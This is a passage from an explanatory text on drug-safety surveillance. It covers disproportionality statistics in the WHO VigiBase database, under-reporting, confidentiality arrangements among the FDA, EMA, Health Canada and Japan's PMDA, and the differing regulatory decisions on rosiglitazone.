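IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

"Observed" is the number of reports that mention both the drug and the reaction. "Expected" is the number of reports on the drug multiplied by the number of reports of the reaction, divided by the total number of reports in the database.

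In a database of 30 million reports, 6,000 might mention the drug and 15,000 might mention liver failure. Liver failure would then appear in 1 report in 2,000 overall, so if the drug had nothing to do with it, we would expect it in about 3 of the drug's 6,000 reports. If it appears in 20, the IC is log₂(20.5/3.5), or about 2.55. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each whole point above that is a doubling, so 1 means about twice as many and 2 about four times.

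Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts keeps very small numbers from producing extreme results. If the expected count is 0.01 and one report arrives, the plain ratio is 100. With the addition, the IC is only about 1.6, equivalent to a ratio of about 3.

Uppsala also works out a lower bound, below which the true value has only a 2.5 per cent probability of lying under the statistical model. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, give a close approximation:

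lower bound ≈ IC − 3.3/√(observed + 0.5) − 2/(observed + 0.5)^1.5

For the 20 liver-failure reports, the lower bound is 2.55 − 0.73 − 0.02 = 1.80. Even at that bound, the pair is reported about three and a half times as often as expected. Assessors normally take an interest when the bound is above zero. Two reports are never enough to raise it above zero, however rare the drug and the reaction, but three sometimes are. The single report with an expected count of 0.01 has a lower bound of about −2.2.

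The bound allows for chance. It does not allow for the ways in which people report, and these can move the IC a long way while the drug's real risk stays the same:

| Change to the worked example | Observed | Expected | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 1.80 |
| Ten of the 20 reports turn out to be duplicates | 10 | 2.99 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| Doctors everywhere report half as much of everything | 10 | 1.50 | 2.39 | 1.32 |
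| News coverage brings in 20 more reports of liver failure on this drug | 40 | 3.01 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| Five million vaccine reports arrive, 15,000 of which mention liver failure | 20 | 5.14 | 1.86 | 1.11 |

Uniform under-reporting does little damage because it shrinks the observed and expected counts together, but uneven reporting does much more. The last row is close to what happened during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, when a very large number of reports on a few products changed the background against which assessors compared every other medicine. Panajotovikj and Mestres left COVID-19 vaccine reports out of their signal calculations.

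### What a high IC leaves open

An IC can't be converted into a risk, because the formula doesn't include the number of patients. The 6,000 reports could come from 60,000 users or from 60 million, and the IC would still be 2.55. *Peripheral Neuropathy Associated With Proteasome Inhibitors and Immunomodulatory Drugs*, a study that used VigiBase, also warns that reports are not all equally likely to describe a reaction the drug caused. The illness being treated can also produce a high IC. People on diabetes medicines have more heart attacks than other people, so reports on these medicines will mention heart attacks more often than the average report, whether or not the medicines contribute.

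A regulator may have to look beyond reports to settle a signal, as happened with statins, the widely used cholesterol medicines. In *Statins, neuromuscular degenerative disease and an amyotrophic lateral sclerosis-like syndrome* (2007), Edwards, Star and Kiuru described VigiBase reports of patients on statins who had developed an illness resembling amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The FDA had also received more reports of ALS in patients on statins than it expected. More reports could not have settled whether statins were responsible, so the agency examined 41 trials that had randomly assigned patients to a statin or a placebo. ALS developed in 9 of about 64,000 patients on a statin and 10 of about 56,000 on a placebo.

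The trials could not rule out a small effect, because there were so few cases and the disease may take years to appear, but they made a large effect unlikely. The FDA could check this only because companies had already run big trials of statins, which nobody has done for most medicines.

### From a number to a warning

A positive lower bound is far too common to count as a signal in the regulators' sense. Panajotovikj and Mestres applied a related measure, the proportional reporting ratio, which compares a reaction's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs. They required at least five reports and a lower confidence limit above 1. In VigiBase, 1.2 million combinations of drug and reaction passed, about 16 per cent of all those reported. An assessor who spent ten minutes on each would need 200,000 hours to read them all once.

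Uppsala therefore ranks the combinations before anyone reads the reports. Its ranking program, vigiRank, uses the disproportionality, how many reports are well documented, how many are recent, how many include a written account and how many countries they come from. Reports from several countries carry extra weight because a local scare or one enthusiastic clinic is less likely to explain them. Staff and outside clinicians then read the reports and ask about timing, recovery and other causes, as the FDA did with ticagrelor. Most combinations go no further, often because the label already mentions the reaction or the patients were taking something else that explains it.

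When the reviewers think a suspicion is worth following up, they write it up and send it to the national centres, which see it before the public does. If the medicine is under patent, the company can comment. The signal later appears in the *WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter*, which also carries news of regulatory decisions from around the world. National centres can also search VigiBase themselves, and the Uppsala centre says they get early, informal word of possible concerns from each other. The public can look up totals for a medicine on the VigiAccess website, but not individual reports.

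The Uppsala centre is a foundation that, according to WHO's *Uppsala Reports*, supports itself by selling products such as WHODrug. Like WHO, it has no power over the sale of medicines. The obligations it sets out for members concern the reports they send in, and it only "asks" members to meet them. A regulator that receives a signal from Uppsala does not have to assess it by a certain date or explain a decision to do nothing. If two countries reach opposite conclusions about the same signal, the programme has no process for resolving the disagreement.

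Member states have not changed this. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted another resolution on pharmacovigilance, WHA79.11. According to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, it calls on governments to strengthen their monitoring and stresses the importance of detecting signals in time. In the winter of 1961, the Uppsala database would have given Canada and Japan better evidence than a company's second-hand account of one German doctor's suspicion, but it could not have made either government decide.

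### How good are the signals?

*A retrospective evaluation of a data mining approach to aid finding new adverse drug reaction signals in the WHO international database* (Lindquist and colleagues, 2000) tested an early version of the Uppsala researchers' method on past data. In the first quarter of 1993, the method would have newly flagged 107 drug-reaction combinations involving new drugs. The researchers checked standard reference books from 2000 to see which of these reactions doctors had come to accept, and found 44 per cent of the combinations listed. Of the combinations that the method had marked as unremarkable, 85 per cent were still missing from the books.

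This is a respectable result for a screening tool, since more than four in ten alarms pointed to something real, some of them years before the reference books listed it. It does not prove that the method gives early warning, because the reports that raised an alarm may also have put the reaction in the books. A reaction missing from the books may simply be unstudied, and Lindquist and colleagues could not dismiss 17 of the unconfirmed combinations as false. The study also compared the method with the older practice of having experts read through the data. The method found six of the ten signals that experts had picked out in the period. Four of those six had reached the reference books by 2000, and none of the four it missed had. This favours the statistical method, but ten signals are too few to settle the question.

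No method of searching the database can find a reaction that nobody reports. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions doctors reported with the number found by closer observation. The median share that went unreported was 94 per cent. For serious reactions, the median was 80 per cent in general practice and about 95 per cent in hospitals.

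The studies covered different drugs and counted unreported reactions in different ways, so we can't use the 94 per cent figure to work out the number of patients from the number of reports. For example, 20 reports of liver failure would not necessarily mean about 330 cases. The review does show that a small number of reports is poor evidence that a harm is rare.

*Vigilance News 36*, a newsletter from the Swiss medicines regulator Swissmedic, gives lack of time and complex paperwork as reasons hospitals don't report possible drug reactions. The details are often already in the patient's discharge letter, but as free text that nobody has time to search. Researchers in southern Switzerland have trained language-processing software to pick out possible reactions from these letters, which would at least spare doctors from having to notice and report each one.

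Reporting habits also differ between countries. In Japan's database, doctors wrote about 70 per cent of the reports for which Panajotovikj and Mestres could identify the type of reporter. In the FDA's database, patients and other consumers wrote 53 per cent, and lawyers wrote 2.5 per cent. A lawsuit in the United States can therefore add reports to VigiBase that have no counterpart elsewhere. An apparent difference between American and Japanese patients may come from differences in who filed the reports.

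The widest gap in reporting is between regions. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 43.7 per cent of the VigiBase reports with a known location come from the Americas, 26.7 per cent from Europe and 21.1 per cent from the Western Pacific. WHO's African region has about 15 per cent of the world's people but supplies 1.6 per cent of the reports. Before 2015, more than 40 per cent of the African reports concerned antiviral medicines, largely because of HIV treatment programmes. Since then, that share has fallen to 18 per cent, while the share concerning vaccines has risen from 7 to 34 per cent. African reporting seems to depend on which health programmes have the staff and money to monitor their own products.

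A small African regulator can learn far more from the pooled reports than from its own about a medicine used worldwide. But the pool has few reports on medicines used mainly in Africa, such as some malaria treatments, and their harms will not show up first in patients in Europe or America. The Uppsala centre and WHO are trying to make reporting easier with VigiMobile, a phone application that replaces paper forms. They trained over 50 vaccine-safety staff to use it in Uganda in May 2025, and more than 60 people in Eritrea that October.

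## Confidentiality arrangements and the monthly meeting of four regulators

Case reports are a small part of what a regulator knows about a medicine. The regulator also holds the company's unpublished trial results, manufacturing details, factory inspection reports, and its own staff's unfinished assessments. A foreign regulator assessing a signal may learn more from one of these documents than from another hundred case reports. But regulators can't put these documents in a shared database like VigiBase, because much of the information belongs to companies and an unfinished assessment may turn out to be wrong.

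Confidentiality arrangements are written understandings that let two regulators share non-public information. The medicines regulators of the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan rely on them when they meet each month to discuss new safety concerns.

### Why the FDA had to change its own rules

US law bars FDA staff from revealing a company's trade secrets outside the health department, except in court cases (*21 USC 331(j)*, reproduced by ProPublica). A trade secret here means a method or process, such as the way a firm makes a tablet.

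For most safety questions, the bigger obstacle was a different FDA regulation, section 20.89 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015). Unless an exception applies, it gives a communication with a foreign official the same status as one with any member of the public. Under a separate rule, once the FDA has given a record to one member of the public, it must make that record available to everyone. If an FDA assessor sent a draft review to a colleague in London and no exception applied, the agency could have had to release the review to anyone who asked.

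The FDA made the exceptions in stages. In November 1993 it issued a rule that let it give foreign officials non-public information on the safety, effectiveness or quality of products, according to Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization*. In *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1995), the agency proposed letting its staff send and receive certain other non-public information without having to make it public.

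The conditions depend on who owns the information. Before receiving a company's confidential commercial information, the foreign agency must state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information secret. It must also promise not to release the information unless the company agrees in writing or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. An FDA official must then find that the company has consented, that sharing the information would serve public health, or that a visiting foreign scientist needs it for a joint review on FDA premises. The public-health ground matters most for drug safety, because it lets the FDA send evidence against a medicine to another government without asking the manufacturer. In 1961, McBride's suspicion could reach London from Sydney only through the company that sold the drug.

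The FDA can share its own documents, such as draft assessments, with a foreign agency without any company's consent. The foreign agency must be able to protect the document and must promise not to release it, and an FDA official must find the exchange reasonably necessary for regulatory cooperation.

Information sent to the United States also needed protection, because a foreign regulator would hesitate to share a suspicion with the FDA if any journalist could then obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2012, Congress amended section 708 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to address this. The amended text in the U.S. Code's *Title 21* lets the FDA withhold foreign information about a drug that has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. The foreign government must have supplied the information voluntarily on condition of secrecy, and a written agreement must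 cover it. The protection lasts for the period set in the agreement, or at most 36 months if none is set, although other exemptions may still apply after that. The FDA cannot use it to withhold information from Congress or defy a court order.

### What the EU and the US promised each other

The FDA, the European Commission and the EMA exchanged letters on 12 September 2003. In its letter, the FDA (2003) listed what the parties could share, including pharmacovigilance data, applications for marketing authorisation, inspection reports and information about "impending regulatory actions". Each side promised to protect the other's confidential information and to consult the other whenever an outsider asked for it. The arrangement was to run for two years, but in 2005 the parties extended it for five more. The EMA and the FDA later extended their arrangement indefinitely (European Medicines Agency,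 2010).

These promises are not legally binding. The FDA wrote in 2003 that the arrangement was not meant to create any legal obligation, and the later documents contain similar wording. The FDA explains in *International Agreements & Information Sharing* that it needs a confidentiality commitment before it can share non-public information, but that the commitment never requires either regulator to share anything. A regulator that finds a danger can therefore keep the finding to itself without breaking any promise.

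The EU and the US came closest to a duty to share information in a working plan they updated in June 2007, the European Medicines Agency's *Confidentiality Arrangements Concluded Between the EU (EC and EMEA) and the US* (2007). An agency requesting information had to mark its request as urgent, expedited or standard, and the other side was supposed to supply the data within 24 hours, four working days or two weeks, respectively.

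Under the plan, each side was also to notify the other before a safety measure became public. The European side was to give notice of any important change to a medicine's product information or licence that would lead to a public announcement. The FDA was to give notice only of a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, or a stricter measure, so it could add a lesser warning without telling the Europeans first.

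The deadlines applied only to sending data. A regulator that received a warning had no deadline for deciding what to do, as in Canada and Japan in 1961. The plan also covered only European medicines that went through the EU's central procedure and nationally authorised ones under referral or arbitration. Many older drugs had only national authorisations, so the two sides could not discuss them under the plan until a dispute reached the European level.

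### Controlling where the information goes next

Experts in the national authorities do much of the EMA's scientific work, so the EMA has to share some of the information it receives. Under a commitment published on the FDA's website, the EMA and the Commission may pass American information to a national authority that has its own arrangement with the FDA. If an authority has no such arrangement yet, the EMA may still give it non-public information, except trade secrets, under the EMA's cooperation agreement with the national authorities.

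Requests from the public are harder to control because EU law gives people a right of access to documents, with exceptions for matters such as commercial interests and unfinished decisions. The EMA and the Commission have promised to rely in good faith on any appropriate exception when somebody requests information the FDA has shared. This is weaker than an unconditional promise of secrecy, because the EU's Court of Justice decides what the exceptions cover. If a court or a parliament demands the information, the two bodies will tell the FDA promptly unless doing so would harm the inquiry.

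In the FDA's staff manual, *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) defines a leak to include telling not only a newspaper but also another American government agency, or a branch of the foreign regulator's government that has not signed a commitment. Foreign regulators have agreed to report a leak of FDA information within one day of discovering it. The FDA then considers whether to stop sharing while it investigates, and its officials can propose ending the commitment. Although the agencies do not bind each other, an FDA employee who improperly discloses the information may face criminal penalties under American law, and an agency that leaks can expect to receive less information in future.

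### Unredacted inspection reports from 2017

The 2003 arrangement left one large gap. For years European regulators sent the FDA their full factory inspection reports, while the FDA blacked out the trade secrets in its own reports before sending them. According to the FDA Law Blog's *Another Brick in the Wall*, the redacted reports were of limited use to European regulators deciding whether to act against an American factory.

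The 2012 amendment to section 708 allowed the FDA to send trade secrets to foreign governments under strict conditions. The FDA commissioner must personally certify that the foreign government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect the secrets. That government must promise secrecy until the company gives permission or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency. Even then, the FDA may send inspection details only if the other government could obtain them anyway and will use them only for civil regulation. It may send other trade secrets only for an investigation or to prompt one, and only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the drug could cause death or serious harm.

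The FDA and the EU took five years to use this power. Brennan (2017) reported the new commitment that August in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, adding that the FDA still had to sign with each EU country before that country could see unredacted inspection reports. The EMA told the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, that the commitment also covers other non-public information from before and after a medicine goes on sale.

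Regulators can assess most safety signals without access to trade secrets. FDA staff did not need to know how the company makes ticagrelor to see that the drug was causing heart block. But if a contaminated batch makes patients ill, as happened with Winthrop's tablets in 1940, the inspection report may be the most important document in the case.

### The arrangements with Japan

Since September 2004, the FDA has been committed to not publishing Japanese information without written permission from its owner or a statement from Japan's PMDA that it is no longer confidential. The FDA also promised to tell the PMDA within two working days if an American court or legislature tried to obtain the information.

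The FDA signed a much longer version, the *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*, on 23 July 2026. It also covers the safety bureau of Japan's health ministry, which matters because the ministry takes the formal decisions. The FDA has certified both Japanese bodies to receive trade secrets. The FDA must limit access to employees who need the information for their work, destroy it when they no longer need it, and report any suspected leak within one day. The document still creates no legal rights or obligations. These arrangements are directly between agencies and don't depend on WHO, which the United States had left six months earlier.

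The EU and Japan exchanged their own letters on 2 February 2007, initially for five years, according to a later letter from the European Medicines Agency (2012) to Tokyo. The latest renewal listed on the agency's *Japan* page was in 2013, for another five years. The two sides have presumably renewed their arrangement since, because Japan still takes part in the monthly meeting, which operates under such arrangements.

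Agencies also send staff to each other. The PMDA has had a representative in the EMA's offices since late 2009, and the FDA and the EMA have each posted liaison officials to the other, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EU/US collaboration on medicines regulation*. A liaison official can find out who is working on a drug and put that person in touch with the right colleague at the official's home agency.

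### How the monthly meeting works

The EMA uses the word "cluster" for its regular meetings with foreign regulators on a particular subject. The oncology cluster came first, in 2004. The pharmacovigilance cluster began in 2013, and the FDA and the EMA announced it in February 2014, when Canada and Japan were only observers. The terms of reference of 28 January 2026 (European Medicines Agency, *Pharmacovigilance Cluster*, 2026) list Health Canada and Japan's PMDA as standing members alongside the EMA and the FDA, which co-chair the meetings.

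Suppose Health Canada's assessors suspect that a heart medicine sold in all four territories causes liver failure, and are considering restricting it. In the week before the next meeting, Health Canada proposes the medicine as a topic. The organisers circulate a draft agenda, and all four agencies must agree on it. They choose topics that are highly relevant to all four and that each can expect to benefit from discussing. A meeting normally has no more than six topics, but the agencies can agree to add an urgent one shortly beforehand.

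The meeting is a video call on a Wednesday between sessions of PRAC, the EMA's safety committee, which meets every month except August. EMA staff and PRAC's chair or vice-chair join the call, sometimes with the PRAC members leading the assessment of the medicine being discussed. The FDA sends people from its centres for drugs and for biological products. The call usually lasts up to two hours, so six topics get about 20 minutes each.

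In that time the Canadians can explain what they have found, what they expect to do and when they plan to announce it. One of the cluster's objectives, under its terms of reference, is for members to hear of a likely measure before the agency has decided on it, and to see what the agency intends to tell the public. Members can also circulate existing documents, such as assessment reports, but the cluster writes no analysis of its own. Its only records are the agenda and a short list of action points, which the members write together and enter in a tracking table.

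If 20 minutes is not enough, the members can arrange a separate call about the medicine. In some cases the Canadians could also listen by telephone while PRAC discusses it. Since the cluster meets between PRAC's meetings, European assessors can take what they hear to the committee within weeks. They would get the Canadians' reasoning as well as the cases, without waiting for a Canadian case report to pass through Uppsala.

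Nobody else may publish what Health Canada told the meeting, or do anything that would lead to its publication, until Health Canada agrees. The other regulators can open their own reviews and act on their own data, but if the Canadian evidence convinces one of them, it cannot show that evidence to doctors in its own country without Health Canada's permission. The terms of reference make no exception for emergencies. Health Canada would probably agree, since it also wants patients to be safe, but a regulator embarrassed by its own delay might refuse.

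Under the agenda rule, a medicine sold only in Canada and Europe would probably not count as being of major relevance to all four agencies, so the Canadian and European regulators would have to discuss it elsewhere. The regular calls, held about eleven times a year, have room for at most about 66 topics annually. But the range of eligible medicines is much wider than in the 2007 plan, because the EMA can now raise anything on PRAC's agenda.

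The cluster still has few members. The FDA also lists Australia and Switzerland as participants, but the European Medicines Agency's *Cluster activities* lists only the four. The two countries may be attending as observers, which requires a suitable confidentiality arrangement and the consent of both the EMA and the FDA. Neither list includes Britain, although its regulator attends the clusters on generic medicines and on pregnancy. Most countries are like Ghana, whose regulator can read VigiBase but would learn of the Canadian measure only when the public does.

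### Coordinating without having to agree

The officials who founded the cluster explained in 2014 that they wanted each agency to understand how the other approached a problem and why it decided as it did. They did not aim for the same conclusion or action on every drug. The two agencies often looked at the same data at almost the same time, and they had already reached different decisions on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

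The founders gave practical reasons for expecting more such differences. The two agencies have different legal powers and work with different health systems. The EU requires a risk management plan for every new medicine. The FDA can require a special safety programme for certain drugs, but this works quite differently from the EU plan. European assessments also go to a central committee, while the FDA has no single body that reviews every recommendation. The agencies can therefore agree that a drug damages the liver and still choose different measures.

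The 2026 terms of reference put more weight on acting together. Their primary goal includes "international coordination of regulatory action", including the timing of public announcements, and the cluster is to reach its final decisions by consensus as far as possible. The EMA also says its clusters in general support greater convergence in regulatory decisions. This is probably only a small departure from the founders' position. The terms of reference define consensus as general verbal agreement and do not list the decisions that need it. The cluster cannot restrict a medicine, and its stated purpose is to support each region's own risk assessment. So the consensus most likely concerns the cluster's own business, such as its agenda and action points.

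Agencies can also coordinate their announcements even when they disagree about the drug. If Health Canada restricts the heart medicine and the FDA does not, American doctors will read the Canadian news that day and ask whether their patients are safe. With a few weeks' notice, the FDA can be ready to explain why it has not done the same.

There is also a case against pressing regulators to agree. If Canada and the FDA had aimed for a common answer on thalidomide in 1960, Kelsey's doubts might have kept the drug out of Canada, but Canada's approval might equally have added to the pressure on her to approve the drug. When agencies judge the same evidence separately, one may catch an error the others missed, and it can tell them at the monthly meeting. EU governments have instead chosen a system in which a referral can force a common decision, and their national authorities have their own alert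 system.

### How much difference the meetings make

There is little evidence that the cluster meetings have helped. The EMA's summary of 20 years of work with the FDA counts 31 clusters by 2023, and its overview of them lists their aims, members and meeting schedules. Neither document mentions a drug-safety decision that changed or came sooner because of a cluster meeting. The pharmacovigilance cluster produces a yearly activity report, but under the terms of reference the report goes to the participants.

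Several regulators, including the EMA and the FDA, also cooperate on inspecting the factories that make active ingredients, and their experience gives some reason for caution. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, a 2026 news item from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes an EMA report on the scheme. The regulators readily shared their inspection plans but had made only moderate progress in sharing inspection reports, and joint inspections had fallen by 50 per cent from the previous reporting period. An arrangement that permits sharing does not ensure that busy agencies will share, particularly when it comes to their findings.

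Researchers could evaluate the pharmacovigilance cluster without access to confidential information. For safety problems that affected both Europe and the United States, they could count the days between the two public warnings and compare the years before 2013 with the years since. A shorter gap since 2013 would be some evidence that the meetings help, but it would not be conclusive, because the EU set up PRAC at about the same time and online publication has made every regulator's announcements easier to follow.

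The meetings also take little time. Eleven two-hour calls come to 22 hours a year, plus preparation. Even if most of the calls change nothing, one serious warning that arrives a month earlier could easily justify the time. It is harder to say whether the meeting would have helped with thalidomide, the case that most needed it. Between December 1961 and March 1962, Canadian officials would have had about three monthly calls with colleagues who knew that the drug was off the market in West Germany and Britain. The calls could not have made them act, but the officials would have had to explain the delay to people who understood the subject.

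### What outsiders cannot check

After a medicine has harmed people, patients want to know when each regulator learned of the danger. For thalidomide we can often give the exact day, but for a medicine that the cluster discusses, those dates are in a tracking table that outsiders do not see. PRAC's published recommendations and the FDA's quarterly list of signals show what each agency was examining, but not whether a foreign colleague had told it of the problem months earlier, so a regulator could receive a warning, do nothing, and later present the danger as new.

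In its July 2026 confidentiality commitment to Japan, the FDA accepts that publishing Japanese information "could seriously jeopardize any further scientific and regulatory interactions" between them. If foreign agencies expected their early suspicions to become public, they would wait until they were sure before telling anyone, and warnings would arrive later. Early publicity can also harm patients directly, because some will stop taking a medicine they need because of a suspicion that turns out to be false.

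This is a good reason for secrecy before a decision, but a much weaker one once every member has announced what it will do. The cluster could then publish the name of the medicine and the dates members discussed it, without releasing any company's data or any draft assessment. Under American law, the special protection for foreign drug information already expires after 36 months unless an agreement sets another period, and Congress and the courts can demand the information sooner. A patient in Canada or Japan who wants to know what the regulator heard, and when, would have to persuade someone with similar power to request the information.

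## Rosiglitazone and oseltamivir: the same evidence, different decisions

Regulators often make different decisions about the same medicine, even when they know what the others have done. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of suspected harm, identified from WHO's lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals. Of the 462 medicines, 43 (9 per cent) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 (39 per cent) in only one country.

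These figures overstate the disagreement, because the researchers did not know which countries had approved each medicine. If a company sold a drug only in France, only France could withdraw it, but the study would still count it as withdrawn in only one country. The figures by continent have the same problem. African countries withdrew 63 of the medicines and European countries 309. Weak monitoring probably explains part of that gap, as Onakpoya and colleagues argue, but some of the drugs may never have been on sale in Africa. More than half of African countries also had no regulator's website to search in 2009.

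Regulators could easily disagree about the evidence behind the withdrawals, because for 71 per cent of the medicines, the strongest evidence before the first withdrawal was case reports.

Regulators can easily find out what other countries have banned, because the United Nations has circulated a list of banned or severely restricted products since the 1980s. Ninan and Wertheimer (2012), in *Withdrawing Drugs in the U.S. Versus Other Countries*, counted only 19 per cent of 151 single-ingredient drugs on the list as banned worldwide. Their method was simple, and a country with no ban on the list may not have reported one. But some of their examples are real disagreements. In June 2009 the EMA recommended the gradual withdrawal of the painkiller dextropropoxyphene. A month later the FDA decided to keep it on sale with a boxed warning, then took it off the market in November 2010 because of dangerous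 heart rhythms.

Perry, Bhasale and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories*, avoided the main weakness of the withdrawal figures. They compared the safety advisories that four national regulators issued from 2007 to 2016, and judged each regulator only on medicines approved in its own country. The 1,441 advisories covered 680 drug risks, meaning combinations of a drug and a harm. Brennan (2019), in *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*, reports the results:

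| Country | Drug risks on which its regulator could have warned | Drug risks on which it did warn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 657 | 344 | 52.4% |
| Canada | 635 | 317 | 49.9% |
| United States | 647 | 265 | 41.0% |
| Australia | 619 | 183 | 29.6% |

All four regulators agreed on the need for a warning only 10 per cent of the time, according to the University of British Columbia, whose researchers took part in the study. If the regulators had decided independently at the rates in the table, all four would have warned about the same risk roughly 3 per cent of the time, so they agreed more often than they would have by chance, but still rarely. The study counted only risks that at least one regulator had warned about, which leaves out every suspicion that all four dismissed.

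The head of the FDA's surveillance office objected that some regulators issue more than one type of advisory, and that the main way to tell doctors about a new risk is to change the label. A regulator that looks silent in the table may have changed the label instead. The objection is fair, but it can't explain every difference between regulators. Health Canada, for example, warned in January 2013 that statins slightly increase the risk of diabetes in some patients, almost a year after the American and Australian regulators.

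Warnings about the same harm also differ in content. *Safety warnings on the same harmful effects of medicines* compares 160 advisories from the same four regulators. Deaths were mentioned in 69 of the advisories. For 11 of the drug risks, only one regulator mentioned deaths or only one left them out.

Inside the EU the gaps are much shorter. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 95 warnings and withdrawals that four national regulators announced for medicines the EMA had assessed. France was consistently the last of the four, but only by 9 to 14 days on average.

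### Rosiglitazone starts out with two different labels

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes by improving their response to insulin. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for use from the start of treatment. The EMA's scientific committee had similar data but refused that use, mainly because it was unsure the drug was safe for the heart. In 2000 Europe authorised rosiglitazone only as a second-line treatment to add to older diabetes pills, and barred it for patients with heart failure. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) reconstructs these decisions from public documents.

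The agencies then changed their positions on combining the drug with insulin. Early trials had linked the combination to heart failure, so Europe barred it from the beginning. The FDA refused to approve it in 2001 but approved it in 2003, even though its reviewers had concluded that the combination increased the risk of cardiac events. In 2007 the FDA advised doctors against the combination, and at the end of that year the EMA removed its ban, which left the two labels similar.

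### The 2007 meta-analysis and the RECORD trial

In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials. Tanne's *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death* reports that they pooled 42 trials, with 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on other treatments or a placebo. The odds ratio for a heart attack was 1.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. If 10 in every 1,000 patients in the comparison group had a heart attack, this would mean about 14 in every 1,000 on rosiglitazone, with an interval from just over 10 to about 20. For death from cardiovascular causes the odds ratio was 1.64, but its interval (0.98 to 2.74) included the possibility of no increase.

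Most of the trials were poor at detecting heart attacks, because companies had run them to measure blood sugar and few patients in any of them had heart attacks. In a later data set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, described in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, 15 trials had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had them in only one group. An odds ratio can't be calculated for a trial with no events. Analysts have to leave the trial out, use a different measure or add a small invented number to each group, and the choice can affect the result. Friedrich, in *Rosiglitazone*, re-analysed the trials with several methods. Two researchers who had published their own warning about the drug replied that every method gave a similar increase in risk, though the increase in cardiovascular deaths was only sometimes statistically significant.

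Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that Nissen and Wolski could do their analysis only because GlaxoSmithKline had been required to post its recent trials on a public website. But regulators already had some warning. In 2006 the company had told the EMA of a possible increase in cardiovascular problems other than heart failure, and the European product information mentioned it from that September. *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill* (Perrone, 2010) reports that Senate investigators concluded the FDA had learned of the drug's heart risks even earlier, in 2005, two years before it made them public.

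The evidence on the other side came mainly from RECORD, the long-term heart-safety trial that the EMA had requested when Europe authorised the drug. The trial randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone with one older diabetes drug or to two older drugs together, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a final hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for hospitalisation or death from a cardiovascular problem. A hazard ratio is like an odds ratio but also accounts for when events happen. Rosiglitazone was therefore no worse than the older drugs on the trial's main measure.

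For heart attacks alone, RECORD found a hazard ratio of 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no extra risk, and Nissen and Wolski's 1.43. RECORD therefore did not refute the meta-analysis on heart attacks, the outcome that mattered most.

The trial's open-label design was also a weakness, because doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A separate committee decided which events counted as heart attacks, but it could judge only the cases that doctors referred to it, and a doctor who thought the drug safe might refer fewer. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, said the FDA would have rejected the protocol if it had seen it beforehand. Some EMA members also criticised the design, although the EMA had asked for the trial.

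In 2007 the FDA's staff disagreed about rosiglitazone. The Office of New Drugs wanted a stronger label and a new trial. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology wanted the drug taken off the market, arguing that the possible harm was serious enough to justify this despite doubt about whether it was real. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, sided with the Office of New Drugs, and the label received a boxed warning that November. The EMA also kept the drug on sale.

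### 23 September 2010

Nissen and Wolski published an update of their analysis in June 2010. On the same day, other researchers published an observational study of elderly American patients that compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, the only other drug on sale that worked the same way. In July the FDA asked 33 outside experts what to do. They voted 20 to 12 to keep rosiglitazone available, though 10 of the 20 wanted its use restricted.

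The agencies announced their decisions in simultaneous briefings on 23 September. The EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone's marketing authorisation throughout the EU, subject to a binding decision by the European Commission. EMA's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of Avandia, Avandamet and Avaglim* (2010) states that the suspension would stay in place unless the company provided convincing data identifying a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA kept the drug on the market, but new patients could get it only if other medicines did not control their blood sugar. Doctors had to document that each patient qualified and knew the risks.

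Officials on both sides played down the difference. Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, said that the agencies had shared data and talked often, but worked in different health systems under different laws and had started from different positions. Europe had already restricted the drug heavily, and the EMA's committee could not find further restrictions that would reduce the risk. The FDA could still add restrictions, and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, pointed to the agency's special powers to limit access to a medicine. Nissen thought that both decisions would virtually end the use of the drug.

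But the agencies also described the evidence differently. The EMA said the accumulated data supported an increased cardiovascular risk. The FDA's Janet Woodcock said there was "considerable uncertainty about this signal and whether or not it is valid", according to WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010).

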